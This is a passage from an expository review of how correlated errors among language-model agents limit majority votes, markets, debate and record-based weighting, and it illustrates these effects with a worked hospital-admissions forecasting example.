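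Shared errors limit how accurate a vote can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, which the study takes as a sign that the models collectively hold more knowledge than the vote captures. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right on 98.7 per cent of questions.

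Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation. This figure overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because it includes bad luck. If two forecasters rightly give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 70 points. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

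### The variance floor

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured shared behaviour in trading decisions. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the recent trend, the volatility, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its value. They estimated how strongly each model's orders responded to the gap, subtracted that response from the orders, and compared the remainders for the 21 pairs of models.

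What was left was correlated, so averaging over more models removes only part of it. Suppose that for each of N agents this remainder has variance σ², and that any two agents' remainders have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is Nσ² from the individual agents plus N(N − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but adding agents doesn't lower the first, so it sets a floor. Ross and colleagues found a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

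| Models averaged | Variance if independent | Variance with the floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Adding a second model gives half of the improvement that averaging can bring. Ross and colleagues checked the formula for groups of two to eight, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The formula leaves out any constant bias that the agents share, which averaging does not reduce.

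The same formula gives the number of independent agents to which a group is equivalent. Dividing one agent's variance by the variance of the group's average gives N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. For the models that Ross and colleagues tested, the limit is about 2.1. In the prediction market that Begin and colleagues ran with copies of one small model, the correlation was 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market's accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 per cent as the number of agents increased from 5 to 40.

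Models from different developers can still make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority matched the human verdict on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. In a simulation where the judges had the same error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

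*Odds Law* (2026) proves that a very large committee's vote will give the right answer if each member remains more likely to be right than wrong, whatever shared causes influence them. But if a common misconception makes every member more likely to be wrong than right on one question in ten, the committee will answer those questions wrongly almost every time.

Forecasters who don't use language models also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the combined forecast of COVID-19 cases that the US Centers for Disease Control published. The combined forecast's average error was 34 per cent lower than a simple baseline's, compared with 33 per cent for the best single model. If the models had been unbiased and their errors independent, the reduction would have been about 97 per cent.

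Ross and colleagues also found that the remainders were more strongly correlated among models with higher general ability. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result but is weaker evidence. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. The remainders also include sensible responses to trends and analysts' views, so two models that use this information well will look correlated.

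Ross and colleagues found no effect of sharing a developer, and concluded that using more providers does not address the main cause. Their sample had at most four same-developer pairs, too few to support that conclusion. Kim and colleagues found an effect in much larger samples. Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

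### Shared errors and the market price

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The agents saw a slightly noisy signal of that value.

The price followed the value more closely as the share of traders that were language models increased. When only models traded, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The price was most accurate with the model that placed the largest orders for a given mispricing, not with the most capable model overall. The agents' similar behavior did no harm here because they were responding to the same accurate information.

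In another version, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25 to 30 per cent. The gap between price and value now grew with the share of language models. With only models trading, it was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. All of the models' orders had pushed the price towards the value when the comments were neutral, but the false comments reduced that share to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet.

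The false comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate. An agent that did so would aim for a price between 92 and 96 when the asset was worth 120, so the experiment partly measures obedience to a false instruction. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times (five times in the version with accurate information), and the models are not recent. Each market contained copies of a single model, which would have failed together even if different models had nothing in common. The simulation therefore does not test the correlation between models that the paper measured earlier.

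The study also does not test selection. Agents had limited cash and holdings, which could restrict their orders, but Ross and colleagues do not report whether agents that lost money traded less afterwards. Selection through losses could not have helped much anyway, because the copies lost together and the noise traders had no better estimate. The limits made the agents more alike, because all of them started with the same portfolio, ran out of cash or shares at about the same time, and reacted in similar ways.

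### Groups that debate before they answer

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and may revise their own. This can correct an agent's mistake, but it can also lead an agent with the right answer to adopt a mistaken majority's answer. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured both effects in groups whose agents all used Qwen3-8B, a small model.

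| Questions | Correct minority agents that joined a wrong majority | Wrong minority agents that joined a correct majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.3% | 65.2% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 51.4% | 73.9% |
| Science (ARC-C) | 22.5% | 74.5% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 41.7% | 79.3% |

Agents followed a correct majority more readily than a wrong one, so debate should help when most agents start out right. Training the agents in whom to consult and how to respond reduced the rate of harmful switching to between 12.5 and 18.3 per cent.

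*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) also found that five GPT-4o agents made more helpful switches than harmful ones when at least one of the other agents was right. But the group's majority vote was right on 77.35 per cent of questions whether or not the agents shared their full reasoning. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports that Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering separately when the answers were combined in the same way. The mix of agents may matter, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

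Promising agents a reward for being right does not replace selection. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes an experiment where the instructions promised debating agents a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce how often they switched from correct answers to wrong ones. The payoff existed only in the instructions, so an agent that switched to a wrong answer had as much influence on the next question as before.

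Debate can also hide which agents were right. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents faced scripted peers that all gave the same wrong answer. Those that gave in still had an internal representation of the intermediate fact behind their original answer. Hiding one small model's earlier answer from it raised the rate at which it gave in from 8 to 89 per cent.

A system that weights agents by their record should score the answers they give before any discussion. If it scores only the final answers, an agent that was correct at first but joined a wrong majority gets the same score as the rest of that majority, and the system cannot learn to give it more weight.

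### Weighting by record: an example

Suppose ten agents forecast how many patients a region's hospitals will admit next week. Admissions vary at random with a standard deviation of 20, so even a perfect forecaster often misses by that much. Nine agents use the same flawed data feed and forecast 10 too many every week. The tenth is right on average. The unweighted average of the ten forecasts is 9 too high.

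Giving more weight to agents with smaller past errors helps little here, because random variation affects every agent's record and makes the records look similar. The average squared error is 500 for each of the nine agents and 400 for the tenth. Weighting agents in inverse proportion to these figures raises the tenth agent's weight only from 10 to 12 per cent, and the combined forecast is still 8.8 too high. More data would not change this. Kohli reports a similarly small benefit with real judges. Weighting them by accuracy, or using another established method, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between their majority vote and independent voting, even when the method could use the correct answers.

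Compounding makes much better use of the same record. Suppose each agent assigns a probability to every possible number of admissions, using a bell curve centred on its forecast with a standard deviation of 20. Each week, the operator multiplies each agent's weight by the probability it gave to the actual number, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The weights move like wealth among Kelly bettors. For these bell curves, the relative entropy of a biased forecast is the squared bias divided by twice the variance, or 10²/(2 × 20²) = 0.125 a week. At that average rate, the tenth agent has half the weight after about 18 weeks and 90 per cent after about 35, which reduces the error in the combined forecast from 9 to 5 and then to 1.

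Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, show that a simple betting contest in which agents reinvest their payoffs can produce this Bayesian weighting. They also propose a contest where each agent chooses a new stake for every question, and the stakes serve as weights. If an agent expects its score to beat a benchmark based on the other agents by A, its expected payoff from a stake of w is

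wA − cw²,

where c is a constant that the designer sets. The best stake is A/(2c), or zero if A is negative. An agent that is good at only one kind of question can then have influence there and nowhere else, which a single stock of wealth does not allow. In their tests, this method predicted about as well as methods that set the weights centrally.

Another approach is to measure what each agent adds to the group. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) describes a rule that drops forecasters who make the group's forecast worse. In the example, the average is 9 too high. Removing the tenth agent would raise that error to 10, while removing any one of the others would lower it to 8.9. The rule therefore keeps only the tenth agent, but it needs about 20 weeks of results to distinguish these differences from random variation.

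All these methods depend on the tenth agent using a different feed. If it used the same feed as the others, any set of weights that sums to one would produce a forecast 10 admissions too high. The operator could still compare past forecasts with outcomes and subtract the average difference from new forecasts. After 25 weeks, the estimate of that difference would have a standard error of 4 admissions. This correction doesn't need an agent with a different feed, but it works only while the error stays about the same.

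Some methods of learning weights can partly make this correction automatically. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) fitted weights to settled ForecastBench questions without requiring the weights to sum to one. If two models both lean towards "yes", weights that sum to less than one can lower their combined forecast. A market of Kelly bettors cannot do this, because its weights are the bettors' wealth shares, which always sum to one.

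Peng and colleagues tested whether two models could together match a better one. With learned weights, 28 per cent of 1,121 pairs matched or beat the best model in their comparison group, compared with 6 per cent for a plain average. Combining more than two models brought no consistent improvement. The test may slightly overstate the method's performance, because related parts of the same question could appear in both the training and test data.

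An agent with a bad record may become useful when conditions change. Suppose the nine agents were right for the first 100 weeks, while the tenth forecast 10 too few admissions. Hospitals then change how they count admissions, and the numbers fall by 10. The tenth agent is now right, and the others are 10 too high. By then, compounding would have reduced the tenth agent's weight to about four in ten million, and it would need about 118 more weeks to reach half the total.

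If the operator never lets a weight fall below 1 per cent, the recovery takes about 37 weeks. This floor is a cruder version of the fix that Easley and colleagues proposed for Bayesian traders in changing markets. Before the change, it would have moved the combined forecast by only 0.1 admissions. A system that deletes bankrupt agents could not recover this way, because it would already have deleted the tenth agent.

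Using agents with different models and data can help before any of them has a record. If four of the nine biased agents switched to a data source that made their forecasts 10 too low, the plain average would be only 1 too high from the first week. If the new source also made their forecasts 10 too high, switching would not improve the average. An operator should therefore look for agents whose errors differ, and different brand names are only a rough guide to that.

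*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that the best way to use five forecasts per question was to divide them among four models. In a study by Begin and colleagues, assigning copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, though any gain in accuracy was within the margin of error. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on the prospects of new ventures in which every combination of forecasters did worse than the best single model. Diversity helps most when the forecasters are about equally good, because a plain average gives a much better forecaster no more weight than the others.

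### When outcomes are late, rare or never observed

The tenth agent needs about 18 outcomes to reach half the weight, which takes four months with weekly forecasts and 18 years with annual ones. Over 18 years, the operator will probably replace the underlying models several times, and an old model's record may be a poor guide to its successor's accuracy.

Rare events make a record even less informative. Suppose an accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening each week. One agent knows this and another believes the chance is 0.5 per cent. If they start with equal weights and the weights compound, the accurate agent needs about 1,130 weeks on average to reach nine times the other's weight. About 11 accidents would happen in that time. Each week without an accident slightly favours the agent that underestimates the risk. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 weeks pass without an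 accident, and the mistaken agent would then have about 1.7 times the accurate agent's weight.

If nobody observes the outcome, the operator may ask another model to judge the answers. Kim and colleagues tested this with questions whose answers they knew. The judging models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They underrated models more accurate than themselves.

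In the hospital example, suppose the true number of admissions is never available, and a judge estimates it from the same flawed feed. The nine biased agents then appear right, and the tenth appears to be 10 admissions too low. Its weight falls from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent in 36 weeks because the reductions compound. A rule that adjusted weights more slowly in response to the judge's estimates would do less damage.

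Even a limited set of known answers can help. Kim and colleagues recommend using them to measure each judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models on four tasks to estimate how their errors are correlated. With these estimates, a committee can allow for shared errors, though not remove them, when it decides how many votes to require. The number depends on whether it is worse to accept a bad case or to reject a good one.

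### What users and developers select for

Outside a market, an agent's influence often depends on how many people use it, and users may care more about price, speed or manner than accuracy. Suppose each agent's weight in the hospital forecast depended on how many users it had, and the nine biased agents gained users 2 per cent a week faster than the tenth because they sounded more confident. Even if the tenth agent made the best forecasts throughout, its weight would fall from 10 to about 4 per cent after a year.

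Choosing the most accurate agent can also harm the group. Ross and colleagues point out that each user has reason to choose the most capable model, even if a more varied population would be better for everyone. But accuracy may be worth the loss of variety. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to rank job applicants. When all the firms used the same model, they were least successful at hiring the applicants whom people rated highest. They were most successful when they used recent models from several developers, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did.

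Developers influence how alike agents are before users make any choice. In preference training, they adjust a model to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this step. For the larger version of Tulu 3, an openly available model, accuracy on questions about common misconceptions rose from 67.9 to 78.1 per cent, but the correlation between copies' errors also rose, from 0.47 to 0.75. As a result, ten copies were equivalent to about 1.3 independent agents instead of 1.9, a loss that developers will miss if they test one copy at a time.

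People who don't share the models' errors can still correct them. On the questions Spiro studied, the Metaculus crowd was more accurate than the best model, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161, but the models saw only each question's title and background, while the crowd could follow the news. Spiro found no clear evidence that the launch of ChatGPT had pulled the crowd towards the models' forecasts, though the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate. If forecasters came to rely on the same few models, fewer people would bet against the models' mistakes.
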